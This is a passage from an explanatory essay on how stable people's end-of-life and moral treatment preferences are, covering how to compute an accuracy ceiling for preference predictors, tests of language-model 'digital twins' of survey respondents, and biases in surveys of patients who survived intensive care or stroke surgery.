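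Mood may affect memory as well as choice. In one experiment, psychologists put people in a good or bad mood and asked whether they would want treatments such as tube feeding if they were in a coma. Four weeks later, the psychologists put them in the same or the opposite mood and asked again. Those in a bad mood the second time changed more of their decisions and had more false memories of their earlier ones. People can also forget what they were deciding about. When 36 psychology students recalled imagined illnesses a month after reading about them, they were less accurate than at first and added details that fitted what they already knew about illness.

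Researchers who want to measure change therefore need to record each answer when the person gives it. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, reviewed 39 studies, of which 34 followed people over time. The other five interviewed people once and asked how their preferences had developed. Such interviews can show how people explain their changes, but they will miss changes that people have forgotten. The review also found little research on people over 80 or people from ethnic minorities. More than half of the measurements concerned specific treatments rather than broader wishes.

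### The same moral question, ten times

In medical studies, patients' health and prospects often change between interviews, so it is hard to tell wavering from a reasonable response to new circumstances. Questions about other people's treatment largely avoid this problem. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. AI developers use similar questions to learn people's moral views, but they usually ask them only once.

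The larger of their two studies worked as follows:

1. Participants attended up to ten sessions over two weeks and compared 60 pairs of patients in each.
2. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited.
3. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled so that people would be less likely to recognise them.
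4. Three of these pairs had an obvious answer and three were controversial.

In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependants. The second would gain 20 years, had one elderly dependant, had waited two years longer and would be able to work more hours. Participants as a whole chose the first patient 63% of the time.

For each pair, the researchers measured how often each person made her most frequent choice. Among the 52 people they analysed, this figure averaged at least 99% for the obvious pairs and 86–88% for the controversial ones. Only five people never changed an answer on any of the six pairs. Murali and colleagues, who counted any single change as instability, would have called the other 47 unstable.

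These percentages also make people look steadier than retest agreement would. A participant who chose the first patient nine times out of ten would score 90% on this measure, but two of her ten answers picked at random would match only 80% of the time.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of the changes. Boerstler and colleagues dropped sessions with a failed attention check. They also asked participants to confirm each choice, and participants went back less than 2% of the time. On the controversial pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 for one pair.

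Close calls explain more of the changed answers. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much weight she gave each feature, then scored the patients with those weights. On the controversial pairs, people changed their answers more often when the two patients had similar scores. Some may have been indifferent, since a person who thinks two patients have equal claims can choose differently each time without having changed her moral view.

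Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each person's answers from each session and compared the models' choices on every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed 80% of the time, only a little more than the 73% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement came from the method, since even models trained on answers from a perfectly consistent rule agreed only 89% of the time.

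The group was small, but a larger follow-up found similar instability. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 404 people who each completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more when the decision was harder for them. Boerstler and colleagues report a similar range for an earlier study on whether to sacrifice some people to save others, in which 8–20% of participants changed their answer.

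Keswani and colleagues also found that about half of the participants were in groups that seemed to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. These people may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, which would make their early answers better evidence of their views, or they may have been working out what they cared about, which would favor the later answers. The 153 least consistent people seemed to keep using many features but change how much weight they gave them. They also answered faster than another group whose individual answers wavered but whose overall approach stayed much the same, so carelessness may explain more of their inconsistency.

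Keswani and colleagues concluded that choices alone can't reveal why a particular person changed, and that researchers also need to ask for reasons. But asking for reasons can change the answer. When interviewers for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) asked people to explain their views, two changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should count. If the daughter had asked her mother in the car what she would hate about living in a nursing home, the mother might have changed her mind too. Her new view might have been more considered, but it would not show that she had held it before her daughter asked.

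## The ceiling that changing answers put on measured accuracy

Scott Kim, a psychiatrist and bioethicist, argued in *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons* (2014) that changing answers limit how well any predictor can do. Kim put the reliability of people's treatment preferences at only 60–80% and concluded that nobody could validate a predictor beyond that level. If so, relatives who correctly predict 68% of answers may already be about as accurate as any study could show, and a P3 or P4 would have little room to improve on them.

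Earp and colleagues accept that Kim may be right, but they write that the only way to come close to proving it would be to build a full prototype and compare its accuracy with current practice. A prototype that did much better than relatives would refute Kim, but one that did no better might just be a bad prototype. Researchers can also estimate the limit without building anything, by asking people the same questions more than once. The limit is higher than Kim's figures suggest.

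### The best possible score

The ceiling is the highest match rate any predictor could achieve on average, given how much the person's own answers vary. Suppose the mother has an 80% chance of refusing a ventilator each time researchers ask, regardless of her other answers. Her retest agreement would be 68%, as in the earlier example, but always predicting "refuse" would match her answers 80% of the time.

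The predictor matches the person's answers more often than she matches her own on a retest, because the prediction is fixed and only her answer can vary. When she answers twice, either answer may be the unusual one.

For yes-or-no questions in general, the argument goes like this:

1. Let p be the chance that a person says yes to a question. It can differ between people and between questions.
2. Two of her answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Retest agreement, r, is the average of this across people and questions.
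3. A predictor that knew p would always give the likelier answer, and would be right with probability max(p, 1 − p), the larger of the two chances. The ceiling is the average of this.
4. The larger chance is never less than p² + (1 − p)², so the ceiling is never less than r.
5. For a given r, the ceiling is highest when every answer is equally noisy. Solving the formula in step 2 for the larger chance then gives (1 + √(2r − 1)) ÷ 2.

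The ceiling therefore lies between these limits:

| Retest agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 75% | 75% | 85% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

Machine-learning researchers call the error of the best possible predictor the Bayes error. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates it in the same way, using only the probability of each answer, without a classifier.

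The ceiling is lowest when people's answers are either completely settled or completely random. With retest agreement of 60%, people would always give the same answer to 20% of the questions and in effect toss a coin on the other 80%. The best predictor would get all of the first group and half of the second right, for an accuracy of 60%. The ceiling is highest when people lean towards one answer on every question and stray from it equally often on each.

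Kim's 60–80% is therefore a lower bound on the ceiling, which could be anywhere from 60% to 89% depending on how the noise is spread. Auriemma and colleagues found that studies of stability differed too much in their methods to pool, so there is no single reliability figure to start from.

### What this implies about relatives

Suppose retest agreement is 75% and surrogates match 68% of answers. If every answer is equally noisy, each one strays from the person's settled preference with probability 0.146. Some correct predictions then count as errors because the person strayed, and some wrong predictions count as correct for the same reason. If surrogates are right about a share a of settled preferences, and their errors have nothing to do with the person's slips, their match rate is:

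0.854 × a + 0.146 × (1 − a)

For this to equal 68%, a must be about 75%. So surrogates would be somewhat more accurate than their match rate, but still wrong about one settled preference in four.

Suppose instead that people have settled answers to half the questions and toss a coin on the rest. Surrogates would match half of the coin tosses by luck, which accounts for 25 of their 68 percentage points of accuracy. The other 43 points must come from the settled half, so surrogates would predict about 86% of settled preferences correctly.

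| With retest agreement of 75% | Half settled, half coin tosses | Equal noise everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 75% | 85% |
| Surrogates' accuracy on settled preferences, if they match 68% | 86% | 75% |
| People who change at least once in 2 interviews | 25% | 25% |
| In 5 interviews | 47% | 55% |
| In 10 interviews | 50% | 79% |

A P4 could raise the match rate by up to 17 points with equal noise, but by at most seven if half the questions have no settled preference behind them.

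Researchers can't distinguish these cases with two interviews, but they could with ten. In Boerstler and colleagues' study, 86–88% of answers about the controversial kidney pairs matched the person's most common choice. This figure is a direct estimate of the ceiling, but it is slightly too high because, with a limited number of answers, chance partly determines which choice is most common.

If all answers were equally noisy, more than half of people would change an answer at least once in five interviews, even though no one's underlying preference had changed.

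### When the calculation fails

The calculation counts every changed answer as noise around a fixed tendency, so it fails if people really change their minds. Suppose the mother firmly wanted a ventilator in March and firmly refused one in April, after her friend died. Someone who knew about the death might have predicted both answers. A ceiling calculated from retest agreement would then be too low. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) treats human retest figures as a lower bound for this reason.

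People can also repeat the same mistake. If the mother wrongly believed that resuscitation nearly always works, she might ask for it every time. Her retest agreement would be perfect, and a daughter who shared the belief might predict her answer correctly every time, but the mother would change that answer once a doctor explained the facts. She might also repeat an answer because she remembered giving it last time, which would make her preference look more settled than it was.

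Collecting all the answers in one sitting creates another problem. If the mother was feeling low that day, she might have leaned towards refusal on all 24 questions. Asking her twice within the hour would miss this, so her retest agreement would be too high. A predictor that had seen some of her answers from that day could also pick up her mood and use it to predict the rest. It might then score above a ceiling calculated from interviews a month apart, but part of that score would come from predicting her mood that day, which is of little use to her daughter a year later.

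### Dividing by retest agreement

Many researchers who test language models on people's survey answers report normalised accuracy, which is the match rate divided by retest agreement. With a match rate of 68% and retest agreement of 75%, surrogates would have a normalised accuracy of 91%.

A score of 100% means that a predictor matches the person as often as she matches herself, and the best predictor can do better than that. With equal noise, a perfect predictor would match her about 85% of the time, compared with 75% for her own repeated answers, and so would score about 114%. The surrogates' score of 91% would then be 80% of the ceiling.

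*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) makes a similar distinction for ratings. It calculates one ceiling from how well a typical person's ratings agree with everyone else's, and a higher one for an ideal model that recovers the true average rating. A model could exceed the first and still fall well short of the second.

When researchers use correlations instead of match rates, they should divide the correlation by the square root of reliability. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) does this for a model that predicted how safe places in images looked to people. The square root, which is the ceiling, was 0.74. The model's correlation with the ratings was 0.26, or 35% of that ceiling. Dividing by the reliability itself would have given about 48%.

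Normalised accuracy can also be high for predictors that know nothing about the person. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the stranger who always said "refuse" matched the answers of 70. With retest agreement of 75%, the stranger's normalised accuracy would be 93%.

### Language-model copies of survey respondents

The best-known use of this measure is in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life story, family, work, health and politics. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. Each participant and their simulation then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and the participants answered them again two weeks later.

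The copies matched 69% of people's first answers, while the people themselves matched 81% when asked again. Dividing 69 by 81 gives a normalised accuracy of 85%, the figure that became widely known. Copies given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalised accuracy of 71%, so the interview added 14 points.

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital copies, or "twins", of 2,058 Americans who had each answered 500 questions. They held back the answers to 88 questions, mostly from classic experiments on judgement, and had a language model predict them from the rest. The twins scored 72% on average, which is 88% of the 82% that people scored against their own earlier answers when they answered again about two weeks or more later.

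But random guessing scored 59%, or 72% after dividing by the retest figure, because near misses earned partial credit. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answered 6 when the person had answered 5 would score 83%. In a less flattering description of the same result, the twins closed about 56% of the gap between random guessing and people's own consistency.

The twins were also given other answers from the same three rounds as the answers they were predicting, while the retest came from a fourth round. Their predictions could therefore have benefited from moods or habits of answering that had faded by the retest, though nobody has shown that they did.

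*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) looked at 68 questions from the same dataset. People's retest consistency averaged 82%, and the language model's accuracy was 76%. The questions people answered inconsistently tended to be harder for the model, with a rank correlation of 0.64. We would expect this correlation if there were a ceiling, and it means that some of the model's errors came from the questions.

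A much harder test followed. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular news article. They scored the twins in the same way and compared them with simpler versions of the model:

| What the model knew about the person | Average score | Average correlation with people's answers |
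|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 62.9% | 0.00 |

Hundreds of personal answers raised the average score by only 1.4 points over a model given no information about the person, and by no reliable amount over one given 14 facts. The correlations are more favourable to the twins because they measure how well the model distinguishes people from one another, but 0.20 is still low. A hospital that saw only the 75% figure might have thought the twins represented these people well.

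Park and colleagues have since repeated their analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic, and got better results. They also fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' answers and tested it on people it had not been trained on. The table covers 150 of the survey questions, and the last column is calculated from the averages.

| Predictor | Match rate | Divided by retest agreement |
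|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen with the interview and other survey answers | 75.2% | 95% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

These copies did capture something about individuals. When the model was given only demographic facts about a person, its answers agreed more with those of a generic copy, not based on any particular person (75%), than with the person's own (61%). When it was given the person's interview and survey answers, it agreed more with the person (73%) than with the generic copy (64%).

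For the 52 yes-or-no questions, retest agreement was 88.4%, which puts the ceiling between 88.4% and 93.8%. The fine-tuned model matched 86.1% of answers, leaving between two and eight points to gain. The two weeks between tests were short enough that few of these attitudes should really have changed. On 108 of 131 questions, participants' consistency was higher than the reliability estimated from a national panel surveyed every two years.

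The better results don't necessarily contradict Peng and colleagues. Opus 5.5 is a stronger model, and its task was also easier in one respect, because it predicted a person's missing survey answers from their other answers to the same survey. The twins had to predict answers to entirely new studies. A P4 would be more like the twins, because few people's emails and health records contain answers to questions like the one about the ventilator.

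The copies also did badly in five economic games, in which participants could earn real money by cooperating or keeping more for themselves. No version of Opus 5.5 predicted people's choices more closely than the average choice did. Adding interviews and survey answers didn't help, even though people were fairly consistent when they played again. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them under different incentives.

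Park and colleagues' personality results show how much a normalised figure can depend on the method. Copies with the interview and survey answers had an average correlation of 0.86 with people's personality profiles, and people's own retest correlation was 0.95. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.91, and the standard correction for unreliability gives 0.88, but Park and colleagues report 1.00. This is probably because they calculated a ratio for each person before averaging, so someone with a very low retest correlation could have an enormous ratio. The copies matched people's profiles less closely than people's own retests did, although a score of 1.00 suggests that they did equally well.

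Even an accurate figure of this kind is of little use for judging what a copy could replace. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that existing tests mainly measure how well twins predict held-back answers, not how much they would reduce the need to question real people.

### Consistent answers can still be wrong

A copy can be very consistent without resembling anyone. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave 30 simulated respondents the same questionnaire 20 times with each of 31 language models. Twenty-three of the models matched or exceeded a published figure for real people's consistency.

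A person's consistent answer can also be mistaken. One question in Twin-2K-500 described a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine the first time, and almost exactly as many refused when asked again, but only 4% of their digital twins refused.

By the usual scoring, most of the twins of people who refused were wrong, and a P4 that made the same error would be dangerous for a patient who distrusts medicine. But some of these people may have refused because they misjudged the risks, and would have accepted after talking with a doctor. Others may have understood the risks and still not wanted to die from something they had chosen to take. A twin that predicted refusal for everyone in both groups would have a perfect match rate, but it would correctly predict the informed choices of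 only the second group.

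## People who recover and people who face the real choice

The mother could understand every risk on a researcher's form and still misjudge what life after a stroke would feel like. Psychologists call a mistake about one's own future feelings an affective forecasting error. People often make it because they overlook adaptation, which means getting used to a new condition and finding other things to enjoy or care about. If healthy people often misjudge serious illness, their answers in matching studies may be poor evidence of what they would choose if they were ill.

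### Life with locked-in syndrome

Someone with locked-in syndrome, which usually follows a stroke in the brainstem, is awake and can think clearly but cannot speak or move her limbs. She may be able to communicate only by moving her eyes. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reports that these patients rate their quality of life higher than carers and relatives assume.

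The best-known evidence is a survey by Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), subtitled *Happy majority, miserable minority*. Members of a French patients' association rated their lives from −5, as bad as the worst period they had ever known, to +5, as good as their best period before locked-in syndrome. Of the 65 patients in the analysis, 47 (72%) gave a rating of 0 or higher, which the researchers counted as happy, and 18 gave negative ratings. Zero is a generous threshold for happiness, and only 38 patients gave clearly positive ratings, according to a news report quoted in Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Ethical Lessons From Locked-In Syndrome*.

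The response rate matters even more. Bruno and colleagues invited 168 people, of whom 91 replied and 65 gave usable answers. The share of those invited who were happy could have been anywhere from 28% to 89%, depending on how many of the people without usable answers were happy. The true share is probably below 72%, because patients who skipped the questions about quality of life had more pain than those who answered them. Patients also needed helpers to fill in the forms, which may have discouraged complaints.

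Many patients die too early to join such a survey. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) cites a death rate of 87% in the first four months when the cause is vascular, such as a stroke. The patients in the French survey had been locked in for a median of eight years. Their answers show that people can live contentedly in a condition that many would expect to find unbearable, but not how likely the mother would be to do so.

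Patients who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. They may have adapted, or the unhappy patients may have died sooner. Rousseau and colleagues sent questionnaires to 197 patients in 2007 and got 67 back, then heard from 39 of the 67 again in 2013. Of the 30 who rated their lives both times, 21 gave the same rating or a higher one. The researchers recorded only two deaths between the surveys, so deaths can't explain much of this stability. But neither team asked people before they became ill how they expected to feel, so neither directly measured a forecasting error.

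A good quality of life also doesn't determine what treatment someone wants. Ratings of well-being are evidence about a patient's present interests, and only indirectly about her choices. In the survey by Bruno and colleagues, 58% of patients did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and only half of the happy patients wanted it. Of the 23 people in the later study who wanted resuscitation in 2007, only 15 still wanted it in 2013. A daughter who wrongly expected her locked-in mother to be miserable could easily still be right that she would refuse resuscitation.

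Whether a forecasting error undermines a refusal depends on why the person refuses. If the mother would refuse a ventilator because she expects to be miserable, learning how people adapt might change her mind, and her uninformed answer would be a poor guide to her informed choice. If she would refuse because she doesn't want her daughter to give up her job, her own future contentment may be irrelevant. Matching studies could separate these cases by asking people whether they would still refuse if they knew they would come to enjoy their lives.

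The Uehiro post argues that people should learn about adaptation before they write a living will, but that doctors should still follow the will. It compares refusing treatment in a living will to the choice of a Jehovah's Witness, who may refuse a blood transfusion even though she would have a good life after it. A reader of the post raised a harder case, in which people know all about adaptation and refuse treatment anyway, but most of them change their minds once they are ill. Better forecasting wouldn't help there, because their earlier and later selves would disagree about what matters, as they may in Dworkin's case of Margo.

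### Predicting a choice that someone later makes

Instead of asking people about hypothetical illnesses, researchers could wait until people face real ones while they still have capacity. They would give the predictor only data from before the decision, record its answer, and then see what the person chose. The cut-off matters because later emails or medical notes might reveal the decision.

*Design of, and enrollment in, the palliative care communication research initiative* (Gramling, Gajary-Coots and colleagues, 2015) describes how to collect much of the necessary data. The researchers recruited people with advanced cancer at two American medical centres when doctors referred them for palliative care. If a patient lacked capacity, they recruited a surrogate instead. Before the consultation, participants said whether they would prefer treatment focused on comfort in their last months, even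 if it meant a shorter life. The researchers recorded the conversations with the palliative care team and tracked the patients' care for the next six months. They wanted to study communication, but a similar study could test whether a relative or a P4 predicted what patients with capacity later chose.

Such a test would come closer to the informed choice than a matching study does, because the patients would have real symptoms and could question a doctor. However, the treatment a patient receives isn't always the one she chose, since it also depends on what doctors offer and on pressure from her family. Researchers would therefore need to record each patient's decision as well as her treatment.

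They would also need to recruit patients before the main decisions. Gramling and colleagues excluded people who were already in hospice or receiving only comfort care, so some of the people who most clearly did not want life-prolonging treatment could not take part. In the first year, 114 of 269 eligible patients or surrogates enrolled. A predictor that did well with cancer patients, who often have weeks to consider a decision, might still do badly with patients who have sudden strokes.

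### Asking just before someone loses capacity

Earp and colleagues propose studying people who are close to losing capacity, but their target is different: the last competent preference. Someone who says what she wants on Monday and becomes unconscious on Wednesday has had little time to change her mind. They would also include people whom researchers recognise only afterwards as having been close to losing capacity. They report no results from this method.

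A few stroke patients might be able to take part. When a stroke blocks the middle cerebral artery, which supplies much of one side of the brain, the brain can swell over several days until the pressure kills the patient. Surgeons can relieve the pressure by temporarily removing a large piece of skull, an operation called hemicraniectomy. Jüttler, Unterberg and colleagues randomly assigned 112 patients aged 61 or over to this operation or to intensive care alone, within about 48 hours of their first symptoms (*Hemicraniectomy in Older Patients with Extensive Middle-Cerebral-Artery Stroke*, 2014). Twelve of the patients consented for themselves. In principle, researchers could have asked those 12 about ventilators too, and compared their answers with their relatives' predictions.

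The 12 would still have been an unusual group. The trial admitted only patients whose consciousness was already reduced, so even those who gave consent may not have been thinking as clearly as usual. They had also agreed to have the operation assigned at random, which someone who firmly objected to it would be unlikely to do.

This design favours people who lose capacity slowly or predictably, but the mother's stroke gave no warning. A frightened patient's answer may also reflect a passing mood, just as people temporarily wanted less treatment after a hospital stay. And if the patient had never considered the question, the interview might create the preference it was supposed to record.

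### Answers from a brain scanner

A few patients with covert awareness may be able to answer questions while they still seem unresponsive. In *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*, Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2010) asked 54 patients in a scanner to imagine playing tennis and then moving around a familiar place, which activate different parts of the brain. Five patients produced the expected activity on request.

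One of the five then answered questions by imagining one scene for "yes" and the other for "no". The researchers asked about facts they could check, such as his father's name. He answered five of the six questions correctly, and the researchers detected no usable response to the sixth. Asking questions with known answers tests the method before anyone relies on it for questions that only the patient can answer.

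A patient who answers "no" to "Do you want us to continue?" expresses a present preference, but his answer doesn't show that he has the capacity to make a medical decision, which requires understanding his prognosis and reasoning about it. If he turned out to have capacity, doctors would no longer need to predict what he wants. If he did not, his answer would still deserve attention, but it might differ from what he last wanted while he had capacity.

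The method also misses people. A patient may not respond in the scanner because she is asleep or because a stroke has damaged her understanding of language, so a lack of response doesn't prove that she is unaware. This leaves little evidence about how such patients feel. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, a paper about their well-being, draws on the surveys of locked-in patients. Those surveys may be too hopeful, because Rousseau and colleagues found that locked-in patients who relied on a yes-or-no code reported a lower quality of life than those who did not.

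### Asking patients whether they agree with what doctors did

Researchers much more often wait until patients recover and ask whether they approve of their treatment. For hemicraniectomy, a brain operation done after a stroke, their answers are very different from what healthy people expect. *Ethical considerations when performing life saving but non restorative neurosurgical intervention* (Honeybul and Ho, 2016) reports a survey of 773 Australian health workers. About 53% would consent to the operation to save their own lives, but fewer than 10% thought it acceptable to survive needing help with most bodily needs. *Decompressive hemicraniectomy for malignant middle cerebral artery territory infarction* (Rahme, Zuccarello and colleagues, 2012) reviews 16 papers and reports that 77% of 209 patients or carers were satisfied and would consent again, even though nearly half of the survivors had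 that level of disability.

Forecasting error could explain part of this gap, but so could differences between the groups. The health workers were imagining a range of outcomes, whereas the people in the review knew the actual outcome. About a quarter of the patients in the review had died. Some of the answers also came from carers, and a validation study needs to check carers' views of what a patient wants.

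Jüttler and colleagues' trial has the same problem. A year after the stroke, the researchers asked survivors, "Do you, in retrospect, consent to the treatment you received?" They report that 63% of those who had the operation consented, and 53% of those who did not have it. But 25 of the 42 survivors could not answer adequately because of aphasia or other effects of brain damage, and carers answered for patients who could not understand the question.

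In *Retrospective agreement and consent to neurocritical care is influenced by functional outcome*, Kiphuth, Köhrmann and colleagues (2010) asked 704 patients of a German neurological intensive care unit, or their relatives, whether they would agree to the same emergency care again, given the outcome a year later. The answers depended heavily on that outcome and on who gave them.

| Patient's condition after a year | Would agree again | Answers that came from relatives |
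|---|---|---|
| No significant disability | 94% | 0 of 155 |
| Mild to moderate disability | 76% | 16 of 96 |
| Severe disability | 19% | 102 of 161 |
| Dead | 38% | 292 of 292 |

Relatives may have approved more often for patients who had died than for severely disabled patients because they thought living with severe disability was worse than death. The work of caring for someone may also have influenced them. The 19% is therefore weaker evidence of severely disabled patients' own views than it seems.

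Asking people once they know the outcome also changes the question. On the fourth day, the mother's doctors can offer only a chance of recovery. She might accept treatment for a 30% chance of living independently, then regret it if she ends up among the other 70%. A daughter who predicted "continue" would have been right about what her mother would choose without knowing the outcome, even though her mother now disapproves.

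In *Intensive care decision‐making, survival and dying well*, Donaldson, Keywood and colleagues (2026) partly avoid this problem by asking about a future decision. They interviewed 26 former intensive care patients and asked what chance of survival would make them willing to go through it again. The median was 30%, but answers ranged from 1% to 90%, and one person would refuse whatever the odds. With so much variation, the daughter could learn little about her mother from the median.

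Several participants said intensive care had changed their outlook and their plans. One remembered begging to die and asking a nurse to turn off the machine. If researchers had questioned these people before, during and after intensive care, they might have got three different answers.

Other small surveys also find high approval among survivors. In *Quality of life in the over-80-year-old medical patient following intensive care*, 24 of 25 former patients said that intensive care had been in their best interest, and 21 would want it again if they needed it, compared with 15 of 27 people in a comparison group. Experience may have made the former patients more favourable, but people who dislike the idea of intensive care may also be less likely to enter it. *Patient Perspectives on Repeat Intubation Following Mechanical Ventilation* (Bondy, Tapia and colleagues, 2026) found that 21 of 27 survivors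 would accept a breathing tube again. Twelve of the 27 remembered nothing of their time on the ventilator, so that time could hardly have informed their answers.

Psychiatrists have a version of this check. *Coercion in psychiatric care* says many of them believe that patients they admit against their will are grateful later, an idea known as the "thank you" test. The paper cites a review in which 33–81% of patients later thought their admission justified or their treatment beneficial. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports a study across ten European countries, in which 63% of the 1,353 patients interviewed after three months approved of their admission. Approval was lower among those who had received forced medication (58%) than among the rest (65%).

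Far fewer people are lost to death in these studies than in studies of severe stroke, so missing answers leave less uncertainty. The European researchers reached two-thirds of their patients. Approval among all the patients would have been 42% if everyone they missed disapproved and 75% if everyone they missed approved. That range is wide, but much narrower than the 28–89% for the locked-in survey.

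The wording of the question can matter as much as who answers. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two-thirds of patients leaving hospital recognised that they had needed to be there, but only just over a third were pleased about it. A patient can accept that doctors had good reason to admit her and still resent it. It would then be correct to predict that she would see the need for admission, but not that she would later be grateful for it.

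### The patients who never report

Schwiddessen, Malinova and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage*, asked patients whether they would still have agreed to their surgery for bleeding in the brain. All 27 who answered for themselves said yes. They made up 9% of the 312 people treated, of whom 98 died in hospital and another 100 died later. The 27 were also younger and had suffered less severe bleeding than the patients whose relatives answered for them.

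That study at least began with people who had all received the treatment. The mother's doctors might withhold it, and she would then almost certainly die. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 stroke patients on ventilators. Each hospital follows the surrogates' predictions, continuing treatment for 60 patients and stopping it for the other 40, who all die.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
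| Doctors continued the ventilator | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, survived and can answer | 20 | 20 |
| Of these, approve of the decision | 16 | 16 |
| Doctors stopped the ventilator and the patient died | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, would have wanted to continue | 4 | 30 |

Both hospitals could truthfully report that 80% of the survivors they asked approved. Yet 30 patients at Hospital B died against their wishes, compared with four at Hospital A. No survey of survivors could reveal this difference, however large the survey or honest the answers.

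A hospital could even raise its approval rate by letting more people die. Suppose ten of the 20 survivors are mildly disabled and nine of them approve, while the other ten are severely disabled and seven approve. If the doctors had stopped treatment for the severely disabled group, approval would have risen from 80% to 90%, but seven people who would have been glad to live would have died.

The same gap distorts any test of a predictor whose advice doctors follow, because the results never include the patients it wrongly predicted would refuse treatment. If wrongly withholding treatment is the worse mistake, as in the earlier example, survivors' approval is least informative about that mistake.

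Researchers could get some of the missing evidence by hiding a predictor's answers from doctors and families. Some patients predicted to refuse treatment would then receive it anyway, and a few would recover enough to say whether the prediction was right. They would not be typical, because their families presumably had some reason to continue. A randomised trial removes that bias, but it is possible only when doctors don't know which treatment is better, and no ethics committee would let researchers remove ventilators at random. In their randomised trial of surgery, Jüttler and colleagues could question patients who had gone without it because 15 of the 62 whose outcome was known were still alive after a year.

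### When treatment creates the approval

Even if all patients survived and answered, their approval might be a result of the treatment. *A study of the opinions of Swedish healthcare personnel regarding acceptable outcome* argues that stroke survivors who approve of surgery may have adapted to a disability they would once have found unacceptable. It concedes that it is hard to claim an operation was against a patient's interests if she doesn't regret it, but it rejects treating her later approval as a kind of consent.

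Jüttler and colleagues' trial is a rough test of this idea. Suppose that treatment had no effect on people's preferences, and that survivors approved only if they had received the option they would have chosen. Because the trial assigned surgery at random, about the same share of each group should have preferred it. In the surgery group, 63% approved, so under these assumptions only about 37% of the other group should have approved of going without surgery, but 53% did.

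Some survivors may therefore have approved of whatever treatment they received. This is weak evidence, because the percentages represent only 17 of 27 people and eight of 15, and the survivors in the two groups may have differed. People could also have been content with their intensive care while wishing they had also had the operation.

To find out how often treatment changes people's minds, researchers would need to record patients' wishes beforehand and ask them again after recovery. If many who had refused treatment later approved of it, their approval should count against a model that predicted refusal only if the model was meant to predict what patients would endorse after recovering, rather than their last competent preferences. But what patients endorse after recovering depends partly on what the doctors do, because patients have to receive treatment before they can be grateful for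 it.

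## How statistical models and language models have been tested

Survivors' approval can depend on which treatment they received. Researchers testing computer models mostly avoid this problem by running matching studies, in which a model makes predictions alongside the relatives or instead of them.

The models have become more personal over time. Rid and Wendler's P3 of 2014 would rely on what similar people want. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020) describes a hypothetical system, Caredecider, that would learn from other patients' decisions but also ask each user extra questions about her own preferences. The P4, proposed in 2024, would rely on the individual's own data. Ferrario and colleagues describe a "race for Px", based on the hypothesis that more detailed data and newer methods will bring predictions closer to what patients want.

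Starke and Jox complained in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (June 2024) that nobody had tested any such predictor. This was fair for machine learning, but they overlooked the simple rules that Houts, Shalowitz and their colleagues had tested years earlier. In 2025, Starke and Jox were among the researchers who published a test.

### Resuscitation wishes in Switzerland

Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a large European survey of older people. They predicted whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped, and trained three models for the purpose:

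1. A simple model used demographic facts, such as age, sex and number of children.
2. A clinical model added information that a hospital would probably have on record, such as illnesses and vaccinations.
3. A personalised model added what people had said about their values and character, such as how much they minded being a burden, how often they prayed and how lonely they were.

They scored the models by fivefold cross-validation. They split the participants into five groups, trained a model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group, so no model was scored on people it had been trained on. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners.

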